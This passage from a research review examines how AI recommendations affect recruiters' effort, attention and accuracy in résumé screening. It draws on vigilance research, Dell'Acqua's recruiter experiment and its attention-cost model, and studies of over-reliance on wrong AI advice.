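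Onnasch and colleagues attribute this to the work involved in choosing an action. Someone who selects an action herself must work out what is happening, and people remember things better when they have produced them than when they have only received them. When a system selects the action, she no longer has to do this work, so she knows less when she has to take over. The equivalent step for a recruiter is from a fit score to an accept-or-reject recommendation. She still has to decide how much a missing qualification matters when she sees only a score, but she can agree with a recommendation without having thought about the qualification at all.

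The explanation is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is based on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, and the same three researchers ran both experiments. The figure also concerns systems that stopped working, which people are almost certain to notice. Hiring software is more likely to keep running and give a bad recommendation that looks like a good one.

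The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the idea that a medium level of automation is best. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, even at low levels. Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions when an automation failure would have serious consequences.

David Kaber, who co-wrote both experiments in which workload rose with automation, questioned whether such findings are consistent enough to guide design. Jamieson and Skraaning share these doubts. They think Onnasch and colleagues chose their experiments reasonably, but that a nuclear control room is fundamentally different from a laboratory task, so researchers should study such systems directly and develop principles from what they observe. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some ways and adding to it in others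 could answer part of Kaber's criticism. The effects of automation may be easier to predict in résumé screening than in a control room, since a recruiter mostly deals with one document at a time and the documents do not affect each other.

Research on driving suggests that the effect of automation depends on what people do with the capacity it frees. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) distinguishes cars that only control their speed from cars that also steer. Drivers of the more automated cars can turn to other activities, while drivers with cruise control still have to watch the road. With both systems, drivers who did something else were less aware of the traffic than people driving manually. Findings on workload remain inconsistent. In some studies described in Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload,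 Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), partial automation produced unsuitable levels of workload, while in others workload was about the same as in manual driving.

### Whether monitoring is tiring

If automation turns people into monitors, its effect on workload depends on how demanding monitoring is. Mackworth found in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals missed more of them after about half an hour, even though the task looks easy because usually nothing happens. Researchers call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement, and many once attributed it to boredom.

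*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence that monitoring is demanding. People rate its workload as high, and higher still when signals take more mental processing to detect. Blood flow in the brain, measured by ultrasound, changes as performance declines. Monitoring also leaves people less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task is difficult. Grier et al. (2003) likewise attribute missed signals to a decline in people's resources for processing information rather than to low alertness.

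Other researchers dispute this explanation. In *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement*, Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) describe an alternative, that people withdraw their attention because the work gives them too little to do. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory of exhausted resources the most popular account, but a vague one. Supporters of the theory have tried to make it more specific. Helton and Russell (2015) say it refers to particular resources for controlling thought, not to a general supply of willpower.

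Researchers also disagree about what gets worse. Suppose a recruiter checks a long series of AI recommendations and overrules those she thinks are wrong. If she catches fewer errors in the second hour, she may have become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, which researchers call a loss of sensitivity. She may instead have become more reluctant to overrule the system, in which case she will also overrule fewer good recommendations. Or she may have stopped paying attention to some candidates.

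These explanations are hard to separate when people seldom raise false alarms. If the recruiter wrongly overrules only one good recommendation in 100, that rate can hardly fall, so growing reluctance to overrule will appear only as missed errors and look like a loss of sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016 and tested it by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. Some participants also saw the names of other creatures, which were easier to mistake for targets than the names of ordinary objects. The researchers compared responses to these names with responses to the targets and found that people had become more reluctant to respond, but no worse at telling the two apart.

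*A Critical Examination Of The Research And Theoretical Underpinnings*, a rebuttal to Thomson and colleagues, argues that they misinterpreted earlier research and left out important parts of it. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of experiments, agrees that they ignored much of the literature but treats the measurement problem as serious. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, also conclude that common vigilance tasks cannot measure sensitivity reliably. According to *The vigilance decrement*, no single explanation is likely to cover every case.

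None of this refutes the finding that people experience monitoring as hard work. A recruiter could become more reluctant to overrule the system and still find the work exhausting. However, a high workload rating doesn't necessarily mean that a task takes much reasoning. A dull task at a forced pace can also produce a high NASA-TLX score through frustration and time pressure.

Most vigilance experiments also ask people to detect something visible, such as a slightly larger circle, whereas a recruiter judges what information means. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, used a task closer to a recruiter's. On each trial, participants saw four three-digit numbers for a second and a half and judged which of two overlapping ranges they came from. One trial in five was a signal. In the last four minutes, participants'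 attention lapsed more often than in the first four, and when it did they were less likely to guess that there was a signal. But they also estimated the average of the numbers more precisely. These changes partly cancelled out, and participants' responses changed little.

Gyles and colleagues note that earlier experiments with symbols and numbers gave very mixed results, including one in which detection improved over time. The steep decline that Mackworth observed may therefore be a poor guide to how long a recruiter can check résumés. Lapses of attention are a more likely problem, because they increased in this task too.

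### Office work with language models

Most of the automation in these experiments controls something or monitors for a signal, whereas language models produce text that someone has to read, judge and often rewrite.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. Respondents generally thought that AI had reduced the effort of thinking critically. They also described a shift in effort from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to adapting the AI's answers, and from carrying out tasks to supervising them. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more.

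This resembles Bainbridge's prediction, except that most respondents felt their effort had fallen. The survey can't show whether it had, because people had to compare a remembered task they had done with AI to an imagined version without it, and someone who did not check an answer may not know how much checking it needed. The link with confidence could also run in either direction. People may think less because they trust the tool, or trust it because they use it for tasks that need little thought.

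In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used EEG to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used neither. Signals from different parts of the brain were most strongly connected in the people who wrote unaided and least connected in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also had more trouble quoting from the essays they had just written.

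The result fits the idea that people do less mental work when software composes the text. It does not show that using ChatGPT harms the brain, although many readers took it to, because weaker connectivity is what one would expect from someone who is composing less. The researchers also described a "cognitive debt" that builds up with use, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided could use it. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the comparison group had already done so three times. The participants came from universities in one area and wrote short essays with nothing at stake, so the results may not apply to experienced professionals whose decisions have consequences.

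Two experiments from 2026 provide better evidence about workload, because participants rated actual tasks with and without AI. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, participants found fact-checking easier when the AI gave correct advice. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making*, clinicians found it easier to assess patients with the AI system. Both groups still put some effort into judging the AI. How much effort AI saves probably depends on what it replaces. The clinicians no longer had to collect data from patients' records, while the fact-checkers already had the evidence in front of them and had less to gain.

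Support can also add material without replacing any. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of dentists looking for tooth decay in X-rays. In one condition, the dentists could switch AI findings on and off.

| Median per X-ray | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 87 s | 109 s |
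| Time looking at the X-ray | 49 s | 54 s |
| Time looking at the rest of the screen | 2.3 s | 5.5 s |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. On average, the dentists first turned the AI on more than two-fifths of the way through and kept it on for about a quarter of the time. They looked back and forth mostly between the X-ray and the AI's list of findings. They seem to have examined the image themselves and then used the AI as a second opinion, which would explain why it saved them no time. Fixations were about as long and as frequent with AI as without it, so there is no sign that the dentists worked harder at any given moment. The study was about usability and does not show whether the additional checking improved their diagnoses.

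### Support that responds to where people look

Most decision support gives everyone the same information, including people who have already seen it. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested a system that reacts to the user's gaze. Twenty-five students, most of them in military training, supervised three simulated drones scouting a route for a convoy while an eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. When something important changed, such as the loss of a drone, the system displayed a message or a flashing box only if the participant did not look at the relevant area within three seconds.

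Everyone completed one trial with the cues and one without. The researchers twice called participants away to do another task, because commanders often face interruptions. They scored performance on the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late strikes on enemy targets. Scores were significantly higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but only participants who had the cues in their second trial clearly improved. Those who had them first scored about the same in both trials.

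Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may help mainly people who already know the task. A simpler possible explanation is that cues and practice each helped by a similar amount. If each adds ten points, participants who get the cues second improve by 20. Those who get them first lose ten points when the cues disappear but gain ten from practice, so their scores stay the same. An experiment with separate groups, which the researchers recommend, would remove the effect of practice.

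It is unclear whether the cues changed workload. Pupil size did not differ significantly in any of the four areas the researchers analysed, and participants did not rate their workload. With the cues, participants looked at the convoy's health for less time (13 seconds compared with 19) and in shorter fixations. But these were the only two significant results in 16 comparisons, and 16 independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance more than half the time. The convoy may also have needed less watching because it was taking less damage.

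Even so, the experiment shows that support can improve performance without taking over any decisions. The system helped participants gather information, but they still had to choose what to do. The support also did not seem to bother them. According to the researchers, 88 percent did not notice the cues, though some participants remembered the messages in the interviews and found them useful.

A recruiting tool could similarly highlight a candidate's employment dates if the recruiter is about to accept a recommendation without having looked at them. A tool without an eye tracker could at least respond when she has not opened the résumé. Such prompts would probably increase her mental workload by sending her back to evidence she had skipped, but that could be worthwhile if the evidence matters.

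### What should carry over to résumé screening

Bainbridge's point about the work that remains should apply to recruiters, because it does not depend on speed. Software that handles the clear cases leaves recruiters with the doubtful ones and removes the easy résumés that gave them some rest in between. Ephrath's finding should also apply, at least to recruiters who, like the dentists, form their own opinion before they look at the AI's.

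The step from analysis to recommendation probably matters in hiring too, but for a different reason than in a cockpit. A pilot whose autopilot fails has to act at once with whatever she knows, while a recruiter whose software fails can open the résumés and start reading. Poor performance after a breakdown is therefore mainly a problem for people who control something that keeps moving. The recruiter's greater risk is never learning that a recommendation was wrong. The closest measure in the meta-analysis is situation awareness, which included failures to notice incorrect advice. Its average correlation with automation was −0.29, so the effect in hiring is unlikely to be as strong as the −0.90 for breakdowns.

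Monitoring fatigue depends heavily on pace. Participants in vigilance experiments usually cannot slow down or return to an event they missed. A recruiter can reread a résumé or take a break, and Mackworth found that a half-hour break or even a phone call could reduce or remove the decline in performance. The findings are more relevant to recruiters whose employers expect them to approve hundreds of recommendations in an afternoon, nearly all of them correct. Feedback also helped Mackworth's participants, but recruiters seldom get any about the people they reject.

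Time pressure also affects how much capacity support can free. Bainbridge's examples suggest that support helps most when people have too much to do, so a recruiter with 1,000 applications and one day should benefit more than a recruiter with 20 applications and a week. It is less certain whether a recruiter's attention would also shrink when she has little to do except accept recommendations, as Young and Stanton's theory implies. She can fill the time with other work, and résumés, unlike traffic, don't change while she looks away.

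## Experiments that measure how hard recruiters work

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, reports the most direct test of whether recruiters put in less effort when their software is reliable. He hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform and asked each to screen 44 applications for a software engineering job. All had at least a year of experience in human resources, and 89 percent were based in the United States. He paid them for one hour at their usual rate, which averaged $40.25 and ranged from $5 to $100, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

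Hiring decisions seldom have a known right answer, so Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes a mathematics test. Recruiters judged only whether each person's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview, and he could compare their decisions with the test results. Each application showed a name and several buttons that recruiters clicked to reveal sections such as education. He measured effort by the number of clicks and seconds the website logged for each application.

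Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of 45 or 46, keeping the groups similar in gender, race, hourly rate and experience on the platform. One group worked without AI. The other three saw an AI recommendation for each candidate and were told in their instructions that the AI was more than 99 percent, about 85 percent or about 75 percent accurate, depending on the group. The 99 percent AI's recommendations were based on the actual test results. The 85 percent AI, which Dell'Acqua calls "good AI", was the best algorithm from an earlier study with about 400 software engineers, and the 75 percent AI, or "bad AI", combined two average ones.

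Everyone screened the first four applications unaided and the next eight with the assigned AI, if any, and learned after each one whether the decision was right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

### Time, agreement and accuracy

The figures below add the differences that Dell'Acqua estimated to the averages of the unaided group.

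| Group | Seconds per application | Followed the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 | – | 72.3% |
| 75 percent AI | 30.2 | 53% | 75.4% |
| 85 percent AI | 18.8 | 74% | 74.4% |
| Perfect AI | 18.8 | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI took ten seconds longer per application than those without AI (95 percent confidence interval: about 4.5 to 15.6 seconds). Those with the 85 percent AI were 1.4 seconds faster than those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (−4.8 to 2.0). Clicks hardly differed, at 8.1 per application without AI, 8.2 with the 85 percent AI and 8.7 with the 75 percent AI.

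The phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" therefore only loosely describes the time results. Recruiters with the better AI did not work measurably less than recruiters with no AI. The two AI groups differed because the worse AI made people slower. Recruiters using the worse AI may have been doing two jobs, like the operators in Ephrath's experiment.

The accuracy results are weaker. Compared with no AI, the 75 percent AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points (0.2 to 6.0) and the 85 percent AI by 2.1 (−0.6 to 4.8). The one-point difference between them was not significant (p = 0.52). Over 100 applications, recruiters with the worse AI would have spent about 19 more minutes than those with the better AI and made about one more correct decision.

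Dell'Acqua also scored each decision by combining its correctness with the recruiter's confidence in it, from 1 for an extremely confident wrong decision to 10 for an extremely confident right one. The unaided group averaged 7.08. The group with the 75 percent AI scored 0.29 points higher than the unaided group, and the group with the 85 percent AI scored 0.08 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups was borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy). A group can score higher by being more confident in its right answers, even if it doesn't have more of them.

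Popular accounts make the result sound firmer than it is. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the findings "clear and striking", which is fair for the findings on time but not for those on accuracy. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, but Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the business writer Ethan Mollick as saying that they made worse ones.

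The agreement figure for recruiters with the 75 percent AI is poor evidence that they checked more carefully, because it is hard to reconcile with their accuracy. With the perfect AI, agreement and accuracy match, as they must when every recommendation is right. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI agreed with it 53 percent of the time and were right 75 percent of the time, which is possible only if they rejected about 95 percent of its wrong recommendations and 31 percent of its right ones. For the 85 percent AI, the same arithmetic gives about 52 percent of the wrong ones and 22 percent of the right ones. Catching 95 percent of errors would be remarkable for people who, unaided, got more than a quarter of candidates wrong. A recruiter who ignored the 75 percent AI completely would have agreed with it about 61 percent of the time, if their errors were unrelated to the AI's. Dell'Acqua does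 not discuss this problem.

He writes that this group learned to work better with its AI, but its accuracy did not improve faster than the unaided group's. Its lead over that group was 3.3 points in the first 16 of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the last 16. It did become quicker, as the extra time fell from 12.5 to 7.8 seconds.

### Attention as a cost

Dell'Acqua explains the effect of AI quality with a model in which a recruiter pays attention only when doing so is worth the effort.

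1. Each candidate is either suitable or unsuitable, and a share *p* of them are suitable.
2. The AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Among suitable candidates, the probability density of a score is *a*·*s*^(*a*−1). Among unsuitable ones, it is *a*·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1). The number *a* is the AI's precision. When *a* is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate and so reveals nothing. As *a* rises, suitable candidates' scores cluster near 1 and unsuitable candidates' scores near 0.
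3. The recruiter uses Bayes' rule to turn the score into the probability *P* that the candidate is suitable:

*P* = *p*·*s*^(*a*−1) ÷ [*p*·*s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*p*)·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1)]

4. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. She can check the candidate at a cost *C*, which is less than ½, and checking always reveals the truth. Her payoff is then 1 − *C*. If she doesn't check, she picks the likelier option, and her expected payoff is *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger.
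5. She therefore checks only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, where the AI leaves her unsure.

A more precise AI pushes *P* towards 0 or 1, so fewer candidates fall in the unsure range and the recruiter checks less. Joint accuracy rises only if the AI's improvement more than makes up for the lost checks.

Suppose a right decision is worth $1 to the recruiter and checking a candidate takes effort she values at 10 cents. If the AI leaves her 85 percent sure of every candidate, she checks them all, because she nets 90 cents per candidate by checking and an average of 85 cents by not checking. She gets 100 out of 100 right. If a better AI leaves her 95 percent sure, she stops checking and gets about 95 right. At 99 percent, she still does not check but gets about 99 right.

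The drop is much smaller in the full model because the AI's confidence varies between candidates. The next table assumes that half the candidates are suitable and that checking again costs 0.1.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Share of candidates she checks | Joint accuracy | Her payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (*a* = 1) | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 75% (*a* = 2) | 80% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
| 87.5% (*a* = 3) | 41% | 98.4% | 0.94 |
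| 96.9% (*a* = 5) | 10% | 99.3% | 0.98 |

As the AI improves, joint accuracy first falls and then rises, as Dell'Acqua's theorem allows. But the recruiter is better off with each improvement, because she values the effort she saves more than the accuracy she loses. Her employer may disagree if a bad hire costs the company far more than a lost bonus costs her.

The model assumes that checking never fails. Dell'Acqua chose this assumption for simplicity and expects the same tension with fallible checking, but the size of the effect depends heavily on it. Recruiters who check might instead ignore the AI and be right 72 percent of the time, like the unaided recruiters in the experiment. If so, and if the other numbers stay the same, joint accuracy is about 79 percent when the AI is 75 percent accurate and 87 percent when it is 85 percent accurate. On these assumptions, the group with the better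 AI should have been clearly more accurate. It wasn't, which suggests that recruiters used good advice badly, and that a rational choice to save effort was not the main reason for the result.

The same assumption leads to the model's second theorem, that underestimating the AI makes joint decisions more accurate. In the experiment, recruiters with the perfect AI overruled it about 15 percent of the time and were wrong each time.

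Qi and Wang (2026) reach a different conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a model in which a worker divides limited capacity between projects. Better AI lets the worker spend less effort on each project and complete more of them, so total output rises if the worker judges the AI correctly. If the worker overrates the AI and withdraws too much effort, output can fall. Underrating the AI only slows the rise in output.

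The two models can both be right because they measure different things. A recruiter who judges 95 of 100 candidates correctly in an hour is less accurate than one who judges 50 of 50 correctly in the same time, but makes 45 more correct decisions. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had a fixed number of applications, so they could not use any time they saved to screen more people.

### AI quality and the level of support

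Dell'Acqua's three AI groups all received a recommendation for each candidate, so the level of support was the same and only its quality differed. Comparing these groups with the unaided one still gives some evidence about the level of support. The AI groups took about 2.4 seconds longer per application on average, but two of them were slightly faster than the unaided group and one was much slower, so adding AI support had no single effect on time.

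Outside hiring, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, varied the form of support while holding the AI's accuracy at 70 percent. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some received a recommendation, others could explore evidence and alternative interpretations without one, and a control group had no AI. People with a plain recommendation were the fastest of the five groups, at 28.9 seconds per decision, and those who explored the evidence were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds. Part of that gap is presumably the time it takes to use the exploration tools.

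Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the recommendations changed the kind of mistakes people made. Participants who received them needed less evidence than the control group to say that a theme was present. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group. People who knew more about the task were just as susceptible to this shift. If the same happened in screening, two recruiters could make the same number of errors, but one could let through more unsuitable candidates and the other could reject more suitable ones.

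Time is also an uncertain measure of effort. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI may have spent the ten extra seconds reading more closely, puzzling over a strange recommendation or hesitating. They opened about as many sections as the other groups, so there is little sign that they looked for more evidence. After the task, Dell'Acqua asked recruiters whether they had exerted maximum effort and investigated all the available information, but he did not publish the results. He did not use the NASA-TLX, so it is unknown whether the slower recruiters found the work harder.

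### Collins's case for less attention

Jason Collins accepts most of Dell'Acqua's numbers but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. The better AI alone would get 85 percent of decisions right, but adding a recruiter reduces this to 74.4 percent. The weaker AI alone would get 75 percent right, and adding a recruiter results in 75.4 percent because the recruiter's changes roughly cancel out. Collins therefore thinks that recruiters with the better AI were too attentive, and that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

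This is hard to fault if accuracy is the only measure, and it agrees with evidence from elsewhere. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, a 2025 study outside hiring, one group knew that its advice was 85 percent accurate but followed it 4.5 percentage points less often than another group did. The first group's accuracy was 2.7 points lower as a result, because the answers people substituted were right only about 25 percent of the time. In hiring itself, the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who apparently made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to get worse hires. The review cautions that such findings do not mean less human discretion is always better.

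The experimental task was much simpler than most hiring. It concerned one ability that a test had already measured, and Dell'Acqua knew exactly how often each AI was right. An employer who never sees how rejected applicants would have performed cannot easily tell an AI that is right 85 percent of the time from one that is right 65 percent of the time. A recruiter may also know something relevant that the data omit, such as what a team lacks. Removing her makes sense only if she does more harm than good to hiring decisions, and the employer needs to measure both.

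Collins also doubts that the effect on accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the result for time. The instructions for the two groups differed in wording as well as percentages. They said the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Either the wording or the percentages could have changed how recruiters behaved, and Collins suspects the percentages did little. Recruiters would have had trouble learning the difference through practice, since over eight applications an AI that is 85 percent accurate makes 1.2 mistakes on average and one that is 75 percent accurate makes two. An experiment that paired each description with each percentage could separate their effects. If modest wording alone kept people alert, an employer could describe a good AI cautiously instead of buying a less accurate one.

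### Differences by experience

Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the 75 percent AI mainly to experienced recruiters. Among those who agreed that they had considerable experience in recruiting, this AI raised correct decisions by 3.1 points over no AI, compared with 0.4 points among the rest. The perfect AI helped the experienced recruiters less, raising correct decisions by 10.9 points among them and 16.8 points among the rest. Experienced recruiters seem to have deviated from the advice more, which doesn't reduce accuracy when the advice is mediocre but reduces it a lot when the advice is always right.

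The results differed similarly by recruiters' experience with AI in recruiting. The AI with 75 percent accuracy added 16 seconds per application and 4.6 percentage points of accuracy for recruiters with that experience, compared with 7 seconds and 1.9 points for those without it.

These differences are too uncertain to guide decisions about who should use which tool. Only about 49 recruiters counted as inexperienced in recruiting, about 12 per group. The 2.7-point gap between experienced and inexperienced recruiters with the 75 percent AI has a standard error of about 3.1, so the true gap could well be zero. Recruiters also rated their own experience after finishing the task, so how it went might have affected their answers.

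### A screening tool that lowered reported workload

Support that helps people compare candidates may affect workload differently from support that recommends a decision. In *BiasEye*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested a system of the first kind with 20 students, who played members of a university laboratory doing a first review for a busy professor. The students scored 40 past applications to a master's programme in information science, rating each applicant's education, competitions, honours and other activities. Half used a basic version of the software, and half used BiasEye, which added publication information and charts showing where each applicant stood among the rest. The researchers excluded one participant from each group, one for finishing suspiciously fast and one because of a corrupted file, which left nine per group.

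After 50 to 70 minutes of scoring, participants rated their workload on ten-point scales based on the NASA-TLX. BiasEye users reported significantly less psychological and time load than users of the basic system (both p < 0.01). The test statistics imply that if every user of the basic system were paired with every BiasEye user, the basic system's user would have the higher rating in about 86 percent of pairs for psychological load and 89 percent for time load.

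One likely reason is that BiasEye replaced a tedious step. Seven of the ten participants with the basic system tried to look up references such as university rankings, and six of them stopped after about 20 applications. BiasEye users had comparisons in front of them throughout. They changed their scores more often during the first round, so they seem to have done more comparing and still found the work easier.

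In a second round, both groups received a summary page with a machine-learning model, trained on their own scores, that predicted the score they would give each applicant. Psychological and physical load fell further in both groups. This comparison is less convincing because revising scores for 20 minutes is lighter work than assigning them for an hour, and everyone did the rounds in the same order. The researchers analysed video of 19 participants and found that 17 revised scores on the model's suggestion. They thought participants tended to rely on it heavily.

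With nine people per group, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, so the true effect may well be smaller than the measured one. Each participant rated only one of the systems in the first round, so a few people who habitually give low ratings could have shifted a group's average. BiasEye users were also more satisfied with their system and may have rated its workload lower for that reason. The paper is also inconsistent about the result, since according to its introduction the added design elements increased cognitive load.

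The ratings are reasonable evidence that BiasEye felt easier to these students. They cannot show that the students judged applicants better, because the applications had no right answers. They also do not contradict Dell'Acqua's finding that an AI can slow recruiters down, because in the first round BiasEye made no recommendations for its users to overrule.

### Hiring experiments with language models

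The main hiring experiments with language models have more often measured who gets hired than how hard recruiters work, and they have not varied the AI's accuracy as Dell'Acqua did. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* describes one that did measure time, at the first stage of recruitment. In mid-2023, a website for remote work offered randomly chosen new employers a first draft of their job post, written by GPT-3.5. About three-quarters accepted, and most of those used the draft without editing it. Writing time fell by 44 percent on average.

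Posts written with AI were 15 percent less likely to lead to a hire. They tended to be vaguer, asking, for example, for an experienced go-getter instead of a programmer with four years of Python. The tool also encouraged employers who were only curious about the applicant pool to post jobs. Employers' use of unedited drafts fits Dell'Acqua's idea that people stop contributing when the machine's work looks good enough. But the lower hiring rate has at least two causes, and only the vagueness would come from reduced effort.

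In two experiments on AI-led interviews, recruiters appear to have skipped material and still chosen better candidates. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) gave some recruiters a report on each candidate's AI interview along with the résumé. In the first experiment, a hiring manager who did not know which recruiter had chosen whom passed 46 percent of the candidates selected with the report and 29 percent of those selected without it (a difference of 17.5 points, standard error 8.5). The estimate that AI interviews would roughly halve recruiters' hours comes from the same project.

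The reports linked to a video and transcript of each interview, which recruiters on the platform typically do not open. In the second experiment, recruiters also ignored the 19,133 applicants who had not completed the interview, although they could choose them. Both habits reduced how much recruiters read, but they still made better selections, probably because the report contained information that the résumé lacked. However, they judged applicants partly on the AI's summary without checking it, and the pass rate would not include applicants who were unfairly rejected.

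In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) used software for a larger part of recruiters' work, the interview. Their field experiment covered 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Either a recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each applicant, or the applicant chose between them. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to offer the applicant a job. Recruiters made offers to 9.73 percent of applicants with the AI interviewer, compared with 8.70 percent of those with human interviewers.

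Recruiters gave less weight to their interview scores and more to the language test when the AI had done the interviewing. They may have been saving effort, since a test score is easier to use than a conversation, or they may have trusted their impression of an interview less because they hadn't taken part in it. If they were saving effort, this resembles Dell'Acqua's pattern, but the results on offers and retention show no sign that their decisions got worse. Applicants who had the AI interview were 17 percent more likely to be hired and stay at least a month.

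Several claimed time savings were calculated without any recruiter using the tool. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) reports 1.70 hours per suitable candidate for one company's system and 3.33 hours for a professional recruiter. The recruiter's figure assumes that one applicant in three is suitable and adds half an hour for an interview. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) compares a language model's processing time with a published average of 7.4 seconds for a recruiter to screen a résumé, and concludes that the model could cut screening time by up to 48 percent and ease recruiters' workload. That holds only if nobody reads the résumés afterwards, because a recruiter who still spends 7.4 seconds on each one saves no time. Dell'Acqua's unaided recruiters took longer than the published average, at 20.2 seconds per résumé.

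## Experiments that give wrong advice: when less effort becomes over-reliance

Researchers who study over-reliance mix wrong recommendations with correct ones and count how often people follow the wrong ones. A recruiter can notice a wrong recommendation only if she reads the résumé. When the recommendation is correct, she makes the right decision by agreeing with it whether or not she has read the résumé, so her decision doesn't show whether she is saving effort sensibly or has stopped checking.

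*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, sorts decisions into four outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| AI is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

An experiment needs to include both correct and incorrect advice, since someone who overrode every recommendation would catch all the errors. For example, if an AI recommends accepting or rejecting 100 applicants and is right about 90 of them, a recruiter who overrode every recommendation would correct the 10 errors but make the wrong decision about the other 90 applicants.

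| What the recruiter does | Errors caught | Correct advice overturned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Checks, and overturns 10% of the correct advice | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 87 |
| Checks, and overturns 4% of the correct advice | 6 of 10 | 3.6 of 90 | 92.4 |

Checking improves accuracy only if the recruiter corrects more errors than she introduces. If she catches six of the AI's ten errors, she must overturn fewer than six (6.7 percent) of its 90 correct recommendations. If the AI is right about only 75 applicants, a recruiter who catches the same share of errors corrects 15 of 25, and she can overturn up to 20 percent of the correct recommendations before accuracy falls. The more accurate the AI is, the better the recruiter must therefore be at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Even the discerning recruiter in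 the last row gains only 2.4 correct decisions, and she may have to read all 100 résumés to do so.

When a recruiter follows wrong advice, the advice may not have caused the mistake, because she might have misjudged the applicant on her own. To measure the advice's harm, researchers need a group that judges the same applicants without it.

### Wrong advice about job applicants

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, made this comparison in five online experiments with 1,403 people. One experiment used 242 human resources (HR) employees, about half of whom worked in recruiting, and the other four used students. Participants were looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They compared 16 two-page résumés with a list of criteria and marked each applicant as suitable or unsuitable. The researchers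 had written the résumés so that half met the criteria. Participants in the advice groups received a recommendation for each applicant, and three-quarters of the recommendations were right.

| Experiment | Participants | Correct decisions without advice | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 370 students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| 1b | 242 HR employees | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
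| 2a | 328 students | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| 2b | 143 students | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| 2c | 320 students | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

There were only two possible answers, so everyone who made a mistake after wrong advice had followed it. The HR employees therefore followed wrong advice 44 percent of the time. But their colleagues without advice misjudged 32 percent of the applicants, so the advice seems to account for only about 12 of the 44 percentage points. In the student experiments, wrong advice reduced correct decisions by 9 to 11 points.

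Correct advice raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points and was three times as common as wrong advice, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In four of the five experiments, people with advice did not differ significantly in overall accuracy from people without it. Reporting only this average would have hidden both effects.

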